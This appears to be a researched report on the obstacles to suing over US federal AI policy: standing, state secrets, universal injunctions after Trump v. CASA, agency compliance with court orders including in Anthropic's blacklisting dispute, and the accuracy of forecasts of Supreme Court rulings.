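Win rates describe only the disputes that judges agree to decide. Nobody can count the lawsuits that people never file because they can't prove an injury, and a judge who dismisses a case for lack of standing doesn't decide whether the policy is legal. A group that suspects the military of using AI to watch Americans usually has trouble proving an injury, while a company on a government blacklist rarely does.

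### Three Supreme Court cases on standing

Standing also requires that the challenged action caused the plaintiff's injury. The test is hardest to meet when the harm has not yet happened or depends on a third party's decisions.

In the Supreme Court's *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, human rights groups and media organizations challenged a 2008 law that lets the government intercept the communications of foreigners abroad without showing probable cause for each target. An appeals court let the suit go ahead because the plaintiffs' work made interception reasonably likely. The justices reversed that ruling by 5 to 4, holding that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending". The plaintiffs' theory rested on five guesses:

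- the government would soon target their foreign contacts,
- it would use this law instead of its other surveillance powers,
- a special surveillance court would approve,
- the interception would work, and
- it would pick up the plaintiffs' own conversations.

If each of five steps has a 90 percent chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the chance of all five happening is only 59 percent. The plaintiffs also pointed to money they had spent on keeping conversations confidential. The majority answered that people can't "manufacture standing" by spending money out of fear. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, thought interception was very likely because the government had strong motives and ample means to listen, and he argued that courts often act on likely harms.

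In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court considered harm that the government allegedly caused through private companies. Two states and five social media users sued Biden administration officials who had pressed platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. A district judge issued a broad injunction, and an appeals court upheld a narrower version. The justices held that none of the plaintiffs had standing. Each needed to show that a particular official had pressed a particular platform about a particular topic before that platform restricted the plaintiff's posts on it. The platforms had started removing similar posts before the officials got involved, so they may have been following their own policies. Because the plaintiffs wanted an order against future pressure, past restrictions counted only as evidence that more were likely.

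Chatbot users would face the same difficulty if they believed that officials had privately pushed a developer to change its model's answers. They would have to connect a specific request to a specific change that affected them. The developer could sue much more easily, since the officials would have pressed it directly.

In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), doctors and medical associations opposed to abortion challenged the government's decision to relax restrictions on the drug mifepristone. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the challengers lacked standing. The doctors neither prescribed nor used the drug, and the Court found their claim that they would lose time and money treating other doctors' patients too speculative. It also held that an organization "cannot spend its way into standing", so the associations' spending on studies and public campaigns did not entitle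 them to sue.

An AI safety group would be in almost the same position if the government dropped a testing requirement for AI models. It might be right about the danger and still be unable to sue. In both *Clapper* and the mifepristone case, the justices rejected the argument that somebody must be able to sue. In the mifepristone case, they added that some issues may belong to the political process.

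### A blacklisted company and a worried group

As the named target of the bans, Anthropic had no trouble with standing, but civil society groups took part in its case only as outside supporters. The *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) asked the D.C. Circuit to accept a brief from the ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology. The groups described how agencies buy Americans' location and browsing data from commercial brokers, and argued that AI could combine it into detailed profiles that current privacy law does little to prevent. The ACLU had represented the losing side in *Clapper*, but this time the groups could raise their concerns in court because a company with an obvious injury had already sued. The judges, however, had to decide only whether the Department of War could exclude Claude, so they had no reason to rule on the surveillance.

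A group has a better chance if one of its members has been personally injured. The Authors Guild won its injunction on behalf of writers who had lost grants. The unions suing over AI searches of non-citizens' social media posts have a harder task, because the Supreme Court, in both *Clapper* and an older case about Army surveillance, *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), rejected injuries that come only from fear of being watched. The unions' best evidence would be a member who lost a visa after an automated search found a post. Freedom of Information Act requests can help a group find such evidence, although the government may withhold classified records.

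### Do dismissals follow ideology?

Many law professors consider standing easy to manipulate. In an influential 1999 article, Richard Pierce examined several Supreme Court cases and a larger number of appeals court rulings on environmental plaintiffs. According to *All Rise! Standing in Judge Betty Fletcher's Court*, he reluctantly concluded that ideology predicted votes better than legal doctrine did, with Republican appointees more likely to restrict standing. But *All Rise!*, which reviewed the standing cases of one liberal Ninth Circuit judge, found many counterexamples.

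Other studies find a smaller role for ideology. *Appellate Judges as Gatekeepers* notes that Frank Cross found only "modest support" for a link between ideology and appeals judges' rulings on such threshold questions. *The Nature of Circuit Court Gatekeeping Decisions* attributes these rulings to the circuit's precedents, the type of litigant, the lower court's decision and, at times, ideology. Staudt studied taxpayers' challenges to government spending at every level of the federal courts. She found that judges followed the law predictably where precedent was clear and higher courts supervised them effectively.

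*Political Appointments and Outcomes in Federal District Courts* (Hübert and Copus, 2021) has the largest sample, about 70,000 civil rights cases before nearly 200 judges. It found that assigning a case to a Republican appointee caused more dismissals and fewer settlements, an overall shift of about 5 percentage points in defendants' favor. That effect is small compared with the gaps between judges in suits against the second Trump administration. The study counted dismissals of every kind, so it can't show how much of the shift came from standing.

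Gentithes (2026) argues that the Roberts Court has turned standing and similar rules into "activist judicial restraints" and applies them unevenly to intervene in political disputes. The three cases above don't fit a partisan account well. In *Clapper*, five Republican appointees protected a surveillance program that the Obama administration was defending. In the two 2024 cases, a conservative Court turned away plaintiffs whose causes conservatives supported. A larger set of cases could still show uneven treatment, and a justice's view of government surveillance may matter more than which party holds the White House.

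### Secrecy, statutes and discretion

Even a plaintiff with a real injury may be unable to prove it without classified evidence. In surveillance cases, according to ACLU and CDT, the government first argues that the plaintiffs can't show that they were monitored. If they can show this from public sources, the government invokes the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security, and asks the judge to dismiss the case. The foundation that runs Wikipedia got past the first argument in its suit against the National Security Agency but lost on the second in 2021.

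The government has a legitimate concern, because real targets could learn from a ruling whether they are being watched. The majority in *Clapper* also said its decision left other ways to review the program. The surveillance court examines the government's procedures, a defendant can contest evidence in a criminal trial, and a communications company can challenge an order to assist. The ACLU and CDT reply that defendants often never learn about the surveillance, partly because investigators sometimes recreate the evidence from another source.

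Military uses of AI lack even these routes to judicial review, because no special court approves them and few ever lead to a criminal trial. A supplier without access to its deployed model, like Anthropic, may know little about a particular use it might want to challenge.

Congress can also limit review by statute. The Administrative Procedure Act does not allow judicial review when another law rules it out, as the export control statute largely does for AI chips. Courts can usually still hear constitutional claims. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court held that judges could not review whether the CIA had met the statutory standard for firing an employee, but could hear his claim that the firing violated the Constitution. A chipmaker that lost a license for criticizing the president would therefore have a much better case than one that objected only that the licensing rule was unwise.

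A third barrier protects choices that the law leaves entirely to an agency. Under *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), courts will normally not review an agency's decision not to enforce the law against someone. If the Federal Trade Commission ignored a developer's deceptive claims about safety, a consumer group probably could not force it to act. Under *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), an agency that receives a lump sum from Congress can generally move money between programs without having to justify the choice in court, so it could close an AI research program this way.

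In 2025 the Supreme Court indicated in two emergency rulings that many claims over cancelled grants belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but generally can't order an agency to restore a grant.

### Do courts defer more in wartime?

*The Supreme Court During Crisis* (Epstein, Ho and colleagues, 2005) examined every civil rights and civil liberties case that the Supreme Court had decided over six decades. When a crisis threatened the country, the justices were substantially more likely to curtail rights in cases unrelated to war. The paper found no such effect in cases about the war itself.

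*The Effect of War on the Supreme Court* conjectures that when the stakes for security are high, the justices may stop weighing rights against safety themselves and instead check whether Congress and the president followed the proper process. *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004) fits this conjecture well. The Court accepted that Congress had authorized the military to detain an American citizen as an enemy combatant, but held that he must have notice of the reasons and a fair chance to rebut them.

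The study shows only that the usual wartime shift against rights is missing from war cases, not that the government does badly in them. Broader measures do point toward deference. In Supreme Court cases from 1933 to 2007 that named the federal government, a cabinet secretary or the president as a party, justices were about 8 percentage points more likely to side with the president during major wars than in peacetime. Both results can be true because many cases involving the president have nothing to do with civil liberties.

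The effect of a crisis may also fade quickly. In a study of the Supreme Court's 1994 to 2004 terms, Levey (2013) found that the Court became more conservative in civil liberties and criminal cases after the September 11 attacks, but only in the 2001 and 2002 terms.

This research suggests that challengers to a military AI policy are better off arguing that Congress never authorized the action or that the agency skipped a step the statute requires. Judges may be more willing to accept these arguments about process than to decide how dangerous a model is. But the studies compare Supreme Court decisions in wartime and peacetime, and don't test how lower courts respond when an agency invokes national security in a purchasing dispute like Anthropic's.

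### Whom a ruling protects after *Trump v. CASA*

Until June 2025, a single district judge could block a federal policy for everyone in the country. In *Trump v. CASA*, six justices held that Congress had probably never given judges that power. Under the ruling, an injunction should reach no further than necessary to give the plaintiffs "complete relief", although other people may benefit incidentally.

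The ruling would have made little difference to Anthropic, because the government's measures had one target. It matters much more when a policy affects many people. If 20 states won an ordinary injunction against a condition on broadband grants, the government could still apply the condition to the other 30. It might also choose not to appeal, which would deny the Supreme Court a chance to strike the condition down everywhere. The Solicitor General promised to appeal his defeats over birthright citizenship and did so, but he made no such promise for other policies.

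Supporters of the limit on universal injunctions say that these orders allowed one judge to decide a national question on a limited factual record, and gave plaintiffs the benefits of a class action without its safeguards. Letting several courts consider a policy may also lead to a better final decision.

The Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA* (2026) counted 34 cases in which courts had issued nationwide injunctions between the inauguration and the *CASA* decision. A year after the decision, 14 were still in effect. Appeals courts or the judges who issued them had canceled five others, but only one of those cancellations relied even partly on *CASA*. Another injunction fell because the states that had won it lacked standing.

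Judges issued nationwide injunctions in another 16 cases during the year after *CASA*. The monthly rate fell by four fifths, from about 6.5 to 1.3. But President Trump also signed fewer executive orders, 104 in that year compared with 164 in the five months before the decision. The number of injunctions per hundred executive orders fell by about a quarter, from 21 to 15. This comparison is crude because many injunctions concerned other kinds of action, but it suggests that much of the decline came from there being fewer new policies to challenge. The effect of *CASA* is also hard to estimate because many lower courts were already narrowing or pausing universal injunctions before it (Sohoni 2026).

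Plaintiffs who want broad protection have four main routes:

| Route | Main limit | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Injunction needed for complete relief | The plaintiff must need an order that broad | 16 new cases in the year after *CASA* |
| Class action | A judge must certify the group | Replaced 3 of the 34 early injunctions; the Supreme Court suspended one |
| Suit by states | Each state needs its own injury | States were plaintiffs in 7 of the 34 early cases and 3 of the 16 later ones |
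| Vacatur of agency action | Does not apply to the president's own acts | Replaced 2 of the 34 early injunctions |

The figures understate the use of class actions and vacatur because the Congressional Research Service left out most cases that relied on them from the start. The figures also show no shift toward suits by states, even though the justices thought states had a stronger claim to broad relief than the other plaintiffs in *CASA*.

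Class actions had an early success in the birthright dispute. Less than two weeks after *CASA*, a judge in New Hampshire provisionally certified a class of affected children, and the Supreme Court later struck down the order in that suit. Lawyers disagree about how widely class actions will work. The Congressional Research Service's *Class Action Lawsuits and Classwide Injunctive Relief* reports that some scholars think certification is fairly easy when a group seeks only an injunction against the government. Bloomberg Government's *Class Actions, Already Weakened, Won't Replace Injunctions* argues that the justices are preparing to restrict class actions too. Justice Samuel Alito warned in *CASA* that careless certification would bring back the universal injunction under another name.

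Vacatur, a court order canceling an agency rule, is probably the most useful route for AI developers. The companies that build leading models are too few to bring a class action, which requires a group too large for its members to sue together conveniently. But a single developer can seek vacatur, which normally frees its competitors from the rule as well. In *CASA*, the justices expressly left open whether courts have this power. Administrations of both parties have disliked it. Congressional Research Service's *"Set Aside" and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act* (2025) recounts that President Biden's Solicitor General argued in 2022 that courts could set a rule aside only for the parties in the case, a position Chief Justice Roberts called "fairly radical".

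### From the easiest action to challenge to the hardest

The fate of the 34 early injunctions helps somewhat in ranking AI policies by how readily a challenger can get useful relief, regardless of whether the policy is lawful. Ten of the injunctions concerned federal funding, and in seven of those disputes a court order was still blocking the policy for everyone a year after *CASA*. Two concerned the ban on transgender military service, and neither dispute still had such an order in place. These groups are small and include only cases in which the challenger had already won once, so the ranking below also relies on the legal barriers.

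| Place | Kind of action | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Public, government-wide punishment of a named company | The injury is obvious, officials' own words supply evidence, and an order for one plaintiff solves the problem |
| 2 | Withholding money from states over their AI laws | Lost money is a concrete injury, and a judge can compare the condition with the statute |
| 3 | A binding agency rule for AI developers | Developers have standing and can seek vacatur, but the agency can try again with better reasons |
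| 4 | Exclusion of a supplier by one department on security grounds | The supplier can sue, but judges give weight to both security concerns and a buyer's freedom to choose |
| 5 | Dismissal of an official who oversees AI policy | The official can sue, but *Slaughter* removed the main legal protection for most commissioners |
| 6 | Export controls on AI chips | Congress ruled out the usual claims, and companies depend on the same agency for licenses |
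| 7 | An order telling agencies to prepare future measures | Usually nobody has an injury until an agency acts |
| 8 | Loosening a safety rule or declining to enforce one | The people at risk are seldom the ones the agency regulates, and courts rarely review a refusal to enforce |
| 9 | Secret military or surveillance use of AI | Potential plaintiffs can't prove that it affected them, and the government can withhold the evidence |

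The fourth and fifth places could easily change. A dismissed official outside the commissions, such as Shira Perlmutter, may have a better case than an excluded supplier, and the full D.C. Circuit could still make supplier exclusions easier to challenge. An action's rank can also change as the government carries it out. The funding provision of the December 2025 order would rise from seventh place to second once a state lost money.

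## Whether the government obeys

A court order changes policy only if officials carry it out. Federal agencies usually comply, and they reported complying within two weeks of the Anthropic injunction of March 2026. But in the second Trump administration's first 15 months, judges found violations in about one in eight of the lawsuits in which courts had blocked its actions. An agency can also follow an order's exact terms and still keep much of the policy the court blocked.

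### Contempt findings without penalties

When someone disobeys an order, the judge can hold them in contempt and fine or jail them. This works well against companies. In the early 1970s a judge scheduled fines of $150,000 a day against IBM, about 5 percent of its daily earnings, for withholding evidence, and the company apparently gave in.

*The Endgame of Administrative Law* (Parrillo 2018) examines what happens when a federal agency disobeys a court order. Parrillo's team searched a database of court opinions and found more than 650, almost all since 1945, in which a court seriously considered contempt against an agency. In 67 of them, a court had found an agency or official in contempt, whether or not a higher court later overturned the finding. The team then searched district court dockets going back to about 1990 and found 1,437 suits with contempt proceedings against an agency, about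 one a week, and 15 more contempt findings. Some of the first 67 findings may also come from those suits, so the share of suits that led to a finding could be from 1 to 6 percent.

Penalties almost never survived:

| Penalty | Cases in which judges tried it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fine on the agency | 13 | Three tiny fines stood, and nobody appealed them |
| Jail for an official | 4, including credible threats | Nobody spent more than a few hours in custody |
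| Fine on an official | 9 | Three stood against disobedient agencies, at $2,000 to $6,500 each |

In 1951 the D.C. Circuit came within two days of jailing the secretary of commerce. The Supreme Court repeatedly postponed the penalty, and the plaintiffs eventually settled on poor terms. In such cases, higher courts usually found some narrow reason to block a penalty and avoided deciding whether judges could impose one at all. They had practical reasons for caution, because it is hard to tell who in a large agency is to blame, and a heavy fine can use up money the agency needs to comply.

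Parrillo thinks contempt findings worked anyway because they shamed people. Officials and government lawyers are surrounded by people who expect agencies to obey courts, so a finding damages their reputations. Agencies often complied as soon as someone asked a court for a finding. He quotes a 1985 report that managers at the Environmental Protection Agency took the threat "quite seriously and personally, even though the threat is not real". But he warned that shaming works only while disobedience is rare, and that in a polarized country one party might stop caring about findings against its own side.

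### The counts since 2025

The Washington Post reviewed 337 lawsuits against the administration in July 2025. Courts had ruled against the administration in 165 of them, and in 57 of those (35 percent) it faced accusations of defying or frustrating the court. These included accusations of slow responses and misstated facts, according to The Independent's *What order?*. The headline of Newser's *Administration Ignores Rulings in 1 of 3 Cases, Analysis Shows* (2025) treats the accusations as proven. Plaintiffs also accused agencies of contempt about once a week under earlier presidents, so a count of accusations can't show how much has changed.

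Thanawala (2026) counted more strictly in *Trump flouts lower court rulings in unprecedented display of executive power*, including only lawsuits in which a district judge had ruled that the government was violating an order. He found at least 31, or about one in eight of the suits in which courts had at least temporarily blocked the administration. Democratic presidents had appointed 22 of the judges who found violations, and Republican presidents 7.

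The largest collection of noncompliance cases concerns habeas corpus, in which immigrants ask a judge to release them from unlawful detention. *Three Hundred Habeas Cases in Which the Government Has Defied Court Orders* (Pompilio and Wittes, 2026) listed 300 cases on the legal website Lawfare, nearly two thirds of them from Minnesota. Within a week the total had passed 350, according to *Katherine Pompilio on Tracking Government Non-Compliance in Habeas Corpus Cases* (Roberts, Pompilio and Patja, 2026). Nobody knows how many habeas orders the government obeyed, so the rate of noncompliance is unknown.

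A judge in New Jersey ordered the government to list its violations of court orders. The government reported 52 in 547 cases, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE and immigration judges refuse to comply with habeas orders*. If each violation came from a different case, the government violated orders in 9.5 percent of the cases, but another judge later called the list incomplete.

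| Count | Violations or accusations | Out of | Who decided that there was a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Post, July 2025 | 57 suits | 165 suits the government had lost at least in part | Nobody; these are accusations |
| Thanawala, May 2026 | 31 suits | About 250 suits in which a court blocked a policy | District judges |
| Pompilio and Wittes, April 2026 | 300 cases | Unknown | Judges, as the researchers read their orders |
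| New Jersey, early 2026 | 52 violations | 547 cases | The government itself |

### Refusal, delay and error

None of these counts separates deliberate refusal from delay or error. The Lawfare tracker comes closest because it sorts cases by what went wrong. One case can appear in several groups. The government missed a filing deadline in 143 cases, sometimes by only an hour, and released someone late in 110. It moved detainees out of the district in 49 cases and deported people despite an order in 8. Pompilio explains in *Tracking Government Non-Compliance in Habeas Corpus Cases* that the tracker counts a transfer as a violation unless the record clearly shows that the order came later, so a few of the 49 may have been lawful.

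Many of the Minnesota violations look like the result of overload. A surge of arrests there produced more cases than an understaffed prosecutors' office could handle. But judges have also described conduct that is hard to blame on workload:

- One judge accused the Justice Department of "hallucinating new text" in an appeals court order on refugees to get the reading it wanted.
- The Department of Homeland Security could not make disaster grants depend on states' help with immigration enforcement. It kept the condition on some grants anyway, to apply if a higher court reversed the order. The judge called this "ham-handed".
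- In detention cases, Judge Richard Boulware found "open defiance" of a judgment he had already issued, Law&Crime reported. That judgment was only declaratory, meaning that it stated the law without ordering anyone to do anything.

The last example gives challengers a reason to ask for an injunction as well as a declaration, because a judge can use contempt to enforce an injunction. Even then, the judge may not be able to tell whether an agency is unable or unwilling to comply. Parrillo (2019) considers this lack of information the central problem in such cases.

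In the end, individual detainees usually got what the judge had ordered. In one case, Judge Donovan Frank, who later heard xAI's suit against Minnesota, ordered the release of an injured man whom immigration agents were guarding in a hospital. When the government missed the deadline to confirm the release, Frank threatened a contempt hearing unless he received an assurance within the hour. The government sent two letters that day, which apparently satisfied him. Pompilio and Wittes found that judges got compliance in almost every case, mostly through threats like this. That finding fits Parrillo's theory better than one would expect from the more combative tone of the administration's lawyers.

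Challengers fared worse in policy disputes. Thanawala reports that officials backed down in only about a third of the 31 lawsuits. In 15 of them, a higher court let the underlying policy continue, limited what the district judge could do about the violation, or both.

The administration sees those 15 cases as vindication. A White House spokeswoman said it would "continue to comply with lawful court rulings", which leaves open who decides whether a ruling is lawful. Will Chamberlain of the Article III Project, a conservative legal group, argued that officials are mostly "complying, appealing and winning". The Justice Department also says it is complying and blames "rogue judges" for the conflict over detention cases, according to Reader Supported News' *How ICE Defies Judges’ Orders to Release Detainees, Step by Step*.

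This defense has some merit. For example, one judge found that the government had disobeyed her ruling on bond hearings for detainees, and an appeals court then held that she had probably exceeded her authority by requiring those hearings nationwide. Leaving out all 15 cases would lower the violation rate from one in eight to about one in sixteen, but doing so would be too generous to the government. A party normally has to obey an order until a court suspends or cancels it, even if the order turns out to be wrong.

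Former judges and legal scholars told Thanawala that they could recall at most a few violations during a full term of any other recent president. Memory is a weak basis for comparison, and Parrillo notes that judges also found that the Obama administration had violated injunctions on offshore drilling and deportations. Still, 31 lawsuits in 15 months is probably far more than usual.

### Keeping a policy after losing in court

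An agency that loses in court can often pursue the same goal lawfully, most directly by using another statute. When the Supreme Court struck down President Trump's emergency tariffs in February 2026, he announced a temporary worldwide tariff under a 1974 trade law the same day. In the Anthropic dispute, Hegseth had invoked two statutes from the start. Mayrell (2026), in *Anthropic Blacklisting Blocked, For Now*, pointed out in April that the company therefore had to win both cases to escape the designation's effects.

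An agency can also reissue a blocked decision with a better explanation. In 2010 a judge blocked the Obama administration's halt to deepwater drilling after the BP oil spill. The Interior Department withdrew the order and issued a very similar one with more reasons. The judge held the department in contempt, but an appeals court reversed that finding because the injunction had not forbidden a new order.

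Judge Lin's final order in August canceled Anthropic's designation and sent it back to the Department of War, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. Hegseth could in principle try to designate Anthropic again, but a longer memorandum would not be enough, because Lin also held that the statute doesn't cover what Anthropic did. She added an injunction partly because canceling the designation would not stop agencies from carrying out the president's directive again. The government had refused to agree to an injunction.

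Purchasing rules may be the easiest way to keep this policy. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Department to put an "any lawful use" term in all its AI contracts. By April the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, was close to approving a similar standard clause. Such a term applies to every supplier, so a company that refused it would lose the work without any official having to call it a security risk or blacklist it. The company could argue that officials had written the clause to punish it, but that is much harder to prove when its competitors face the same terms.

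Sometimes an agency replaces a blocked measure with a smaller one that has much the same effect. A judge permanently stopped the Education Department from ending grants for school psychologists and social workers. The department then imposed new rules, including an initial limit of six months' funding. It said it wanted to see progress before paying more, and argued that the order did not forbid the new rules. Some districts sent layoff notices because they had no guarantee of funding for the full year. As of May 2026, the judge had not ruled on the limit.

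An agency can obey a court order as it applies to the plaintiff but keep applying its own view of the law to everyone else, which lawyers call nonacquiescence. Parrillo treats this as separate from disobedience and notes that several agencies do it regularly. It has become easier since *Trump v. CASA* narrowed injunctions.

### What agencies and contractors did after the Anthropic injunction

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) required the government to report by April 6 on how it had complied with the March injunction. On April 2 the Department of War sent its senior leaders a memorandum about the order. According to Mayrell, the government certified that agencies had withdrawn their guidance against Anthropic, restored access to Claude and told contractors to reinstate it. GSA announced that it would again offer Anthropic's models in its own chat service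 and on its main list of approved products. Swift (2026) reported in *Federal workers can log back in to Anthropic's Claude following US injunction* that employees who had lost access were receiving notices that they could use Claude again.

Most of these details come from the government, but Lin later accepted that it had complied. In the summer, the government argued that Anthropic needed no permanent protection because agencies had not terminated its contracts, and Lin replied that the injunction was the reason they had not.

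The Department obeyed the injunction but said in its compliance report that it would "continue to transition from Anthropic to other AI providers", according to MLex's *US says it's in compliance with injunction blocking Anthropic risk designation* (2026). The injunction allowed this, and the separate exclusion under section 4713 was still in force.

There is much less evidence about contractors. Lin's August ruling describes defense contractors looking for ways to drop Claude, but that was before the March injunction. Nobody seems to have published a count of the customers who returned or stayed away afterward. Even if many stayed away, fear of the blocked measures might not be the reason, since the section 4713 exclusion still prevented them from using Claude on defense contracts.

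Lawyers encouraged caution. A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* told contractors to be ready to change course at short notice if an appeals court revived the restrictions. More than four months into the injunction, National Law Review's *The Government's Attempted Anthropic Ban* (2026) advised them to find every use of Claude, including inside other companies' software, and to plan for replacing it, though it said this did not necessarily mean abandoning Anthropic. But the planning costs money, which a contractor choosing a new AI supplier can avoid by choosing a competitor, and courts cannot order private customers to return to Anthropic.

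### How well the counts apply to AI

Most of the violations judges have found concern immigration, spending or layoffs. Orders in AI cases may be easier to enforce. Parrillo found that problems are most common when a court tells an agency to *do* something, such as write a regulation by a deadline. Lifting a ban on a supplier mainly means withdrawing memoranda and restoring accounts. The government also has only a few AI orders to follow, compared with thousands of habeas cases that can have deadlines of a day or two. A company like Anthropic can also see whether its customers have regained access, and can afford to go back to court if they haven't.

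For an AI policy that matters to the president, the 31 policy lawsuits are a better guide than the habeas cases. Based on those lawsuits, a reasonable starting estimate is a risk of about one in eight that a judge who blocks the policy will later find that the government violated the order. The risk is probably higher for an order to restore funding and lower for a simple order to lift a ban. The government's conduct after the March injunction supports the lower estimate for lifting a ban, but it is only one case.

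The rate can't include violations that nobody discovers. An official who quietly tells contractors to avoid a company may leave no document for a judge to examine. If a court limited a secret military use of AI, the plaintiffs would have even less chance of checking whether the government complied. They would largely depend on the agency to report its own violations, and in New Jersey such a report proved incomplete.

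## How well court rulings can be predicted

The best forecasting methods correctly predict the winner in roughly 75 to 80 percent of the cases the Supreme Court decides after argument. But the Court reverses most of the decisions it reviews, so someone who predicts reversal every time is right almost as often. Challengers to federal AI policy depend mainly on temporary orders and on rulings by district judges and appeals panels, and researchers have hardly tested forecasts of these decisions.

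### Scoring a forecast

Suppose the Supreme Court decides 100 cases and reverses the lower court in 70 of them. Someone who knows no law can predict reversal every time and get 70 right. A model with 75 percent accuracy might do it like this:

| | Court reverses | Court affirms |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicts reversal | 65 | 20 |
| Model predicts affirmance | 5 | 10 |

The model beats the simple rule by only five cases, and it misses 20 of the 30 affirmances. Those misses matter to a challenger who won in the lower court and needs the Supreme Court to affirm. The five-point lead could also be luck, because the Court decides only about 60 cases a term, and with so few, chance can move a forecaster's accuracy by 11 points in either direction.

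The 70 percent in this example is a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs in similar cases. Base rates differ between courts. The D.C. Circuit overturned about 15 percent of the agency decisions it reviewed in the year to September 2025, so someone who always predicted a win for the agency would have been right about 85 percent of the time.

Accuracy also doesn't measure confidence. A contractor deciding whether to replace Claude needs to know whether Anthropic has a 55 percent or a 95 percent chance of winning, not just that it is expected to win. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she gives a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time. But calibration isn't enough either, because someone who gives every Supreme Court case a 70 percent chance of reversal will be well calibrated without being able to tell which cases are more likely to be reversed.

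The Brier score rewards both calibration and the ability to tell cases apart. For each case, take the gap between the forecast and the result, counting the result as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Then square the gaps and average them. A perfect score is 0, and saying 50 percent every time scores 0.25. Here two invented forecasters estimate a challenger's chance of winning three cases:

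| Case | Result | Cautious forecast | Squared gap | Bold forecast | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Won (1) | 90% | 0.01 | 100% | 0.00 |
| B | Lost (0) | 70% | 0.49 | 100% | 1.00 |
| C | Lost (0) | 40% | 0.16 | 0% | 0.00 |
| **Brier score** | | | **0.22** | | **0.33** |

Both forecasters favored the right side in two out of three cases. The bold forecaster scores worse than both the other forecaster and someone who said 50 percent each time, because she was certain of the wrong outcome in case B.

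### A model against 83 legal experts

The first well-known public test took place in the Supreme Court's 2002–03 term. Before oral argument in each case, a team of political scientists and law professors posted forecasts from a statistical model and from legal experts. *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making* (Martin, Quinn and colleagues, 2004) describes the test.

The model used six facts about each case:

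- the circuit it came from,
- the area of law,
- the type of petitioner (the side asking the Court to overturn the decision),
- the type of respondent (the other side),
- whether the lower court's decision was liberal or conservative, and
- whether the petitioner argued that a law or practice was unconstitutional.

The team built a decision tree for each justice from the 628 cases that the same nine justices had already decided. Each tree is a series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a prediction.

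*Grutter v. Bollinger* (2003) shows how the tree for Justice Sandra Day O'Connor worked. An appeals court had upheld a law school's use of race in admissions, which the team coded as a liberal decision. The first question in her tree was whether the lower court's decision was liberal. Because it was, the tree predicted without further questions that she would vote to reverse. A conservative decision would have led to more questions, such as whether it came from the Second Circuit, whose conservative decisions she tended to affirm.

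O'Connor voted to affirm, so the prediction was wrong. The six facts were identical in *Gratz v. Bollinger*, a companion case about undergraduate admissions, so the tree gave the same prediction, and there it was right. O'Connor saw a difference between a law school that considered each applicant individually and a college that automatically gave points for race, but the model had no way to represent that difference.

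The model predicted the winner in 51 of 68 cases, or 75 percent, while 59 percent of the experts' 171 predictions were right. The experts were 71 academics and 12 appellate lawyers, and 38 of them had clerked at the Supreme Court. They predicted only cases in their own fields and could read whatever they liked. Using the experts' majority view in each case improves their result somewhat, to 40 cases right, 21 wrong and 7 inconclusive.

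The model correctly predicted 67 percent of individual votes, and the experts 68 percent. The experts did worse on case outcomes mainly because they were bad at predicting O'Connor, who often cast the deciding vote. They did better when a case depended on technical legal details. In a dispute about moving a lawsuit from state to federal court, all three experts correctly predicted a unanimous affirmance, while the model predicted a 5–4 reversal. *The Supreme Court Forecasting Project* (Ruger, Kim and colleagues, 2004), the team's longer account, reports that the model was particularly good at economic cases and the experts relatively good at cases about judicial power.

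Many disputes over AI policy depend on the kinds of details the model left out. A tree that uses only these six facts could not distinguish "manipulate" from "subvert" in the two supply chain statutes.

### Two centuries of cases and an online crowd

The 2002 model worked only for one set of nine justices. Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2017), in *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court*, built one that worked for any set. They used a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, each built from a random part of the data. They predicted each term's rulings using only information from before that term.

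The random forest correctly predicted about 70.2 percent of some 28,000 decisions from 1816 to 2015, and 71.9 percent of about 240,000 votes. According to The Living Library, always guessing reversal would have been right in 63 percent of cases over the last 35 terms of that period. A tougher rule is to predict whichever result was more common in the previous ten years. Over the last century of the data, the random forest beat a rule of this kind by nearly five percentage points.

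Some of that lead may have come from information a litigant wouldn't have in time. Stiglitz (2026) points out in *The Predictable Court* that the inputs included the date of the Court's decision. Divided courts tend to take longer, so the date is a clue to the result, but nobody knows the date until the Court rules.

Josh Blackman, one of the random forest's creators, started an online league called FantasySCOTUS in 2009, where anyone could predict the justices' votes. In The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), he recalls that the best players got up to 85 percent of cases right. That figure is a poor guide to how well ordinary players predicted, because in a league with thousands of members a few will score very well partly by luck.

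Combining the players' predictions reduces the role of luck. *Crowdsourcing accurately and robustly predicts Supreme Court decisions* (2017) tested more than 275,000 ways of combining them, and the best was right more than 80 percent of the time. That figure probably overstates how accurate the crowd could have been in practice, because a forecaster has to choose a method before knowing which one will do best. Stiglitz reports that in the 2024–25 term the league's crowd correctly predicted about 76 percent of cases and about 80 percent of votes. Blackman says interest in the league has faded since its early years, partly because the newer justices have made the Court more predictable.

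### Reading the justices' questions

Lawyers have long noticed that justices tend to question the losing side harder. CourtCast, a model built by the data scientist Chris Nasrallah, uses this pattern to predict rulings from three measures taken from argument transcripts, including how many words the justices spoke to each lawyer. ABA Journal's *Computer model uses SCOTUS arguments to predict outcomes* gives its accuracy as 70 percent. Petitioners had won 68 percent of argued cases under Chief Justice Roberts, so the model was only two percentage points more accurate than always picking the petitioner.

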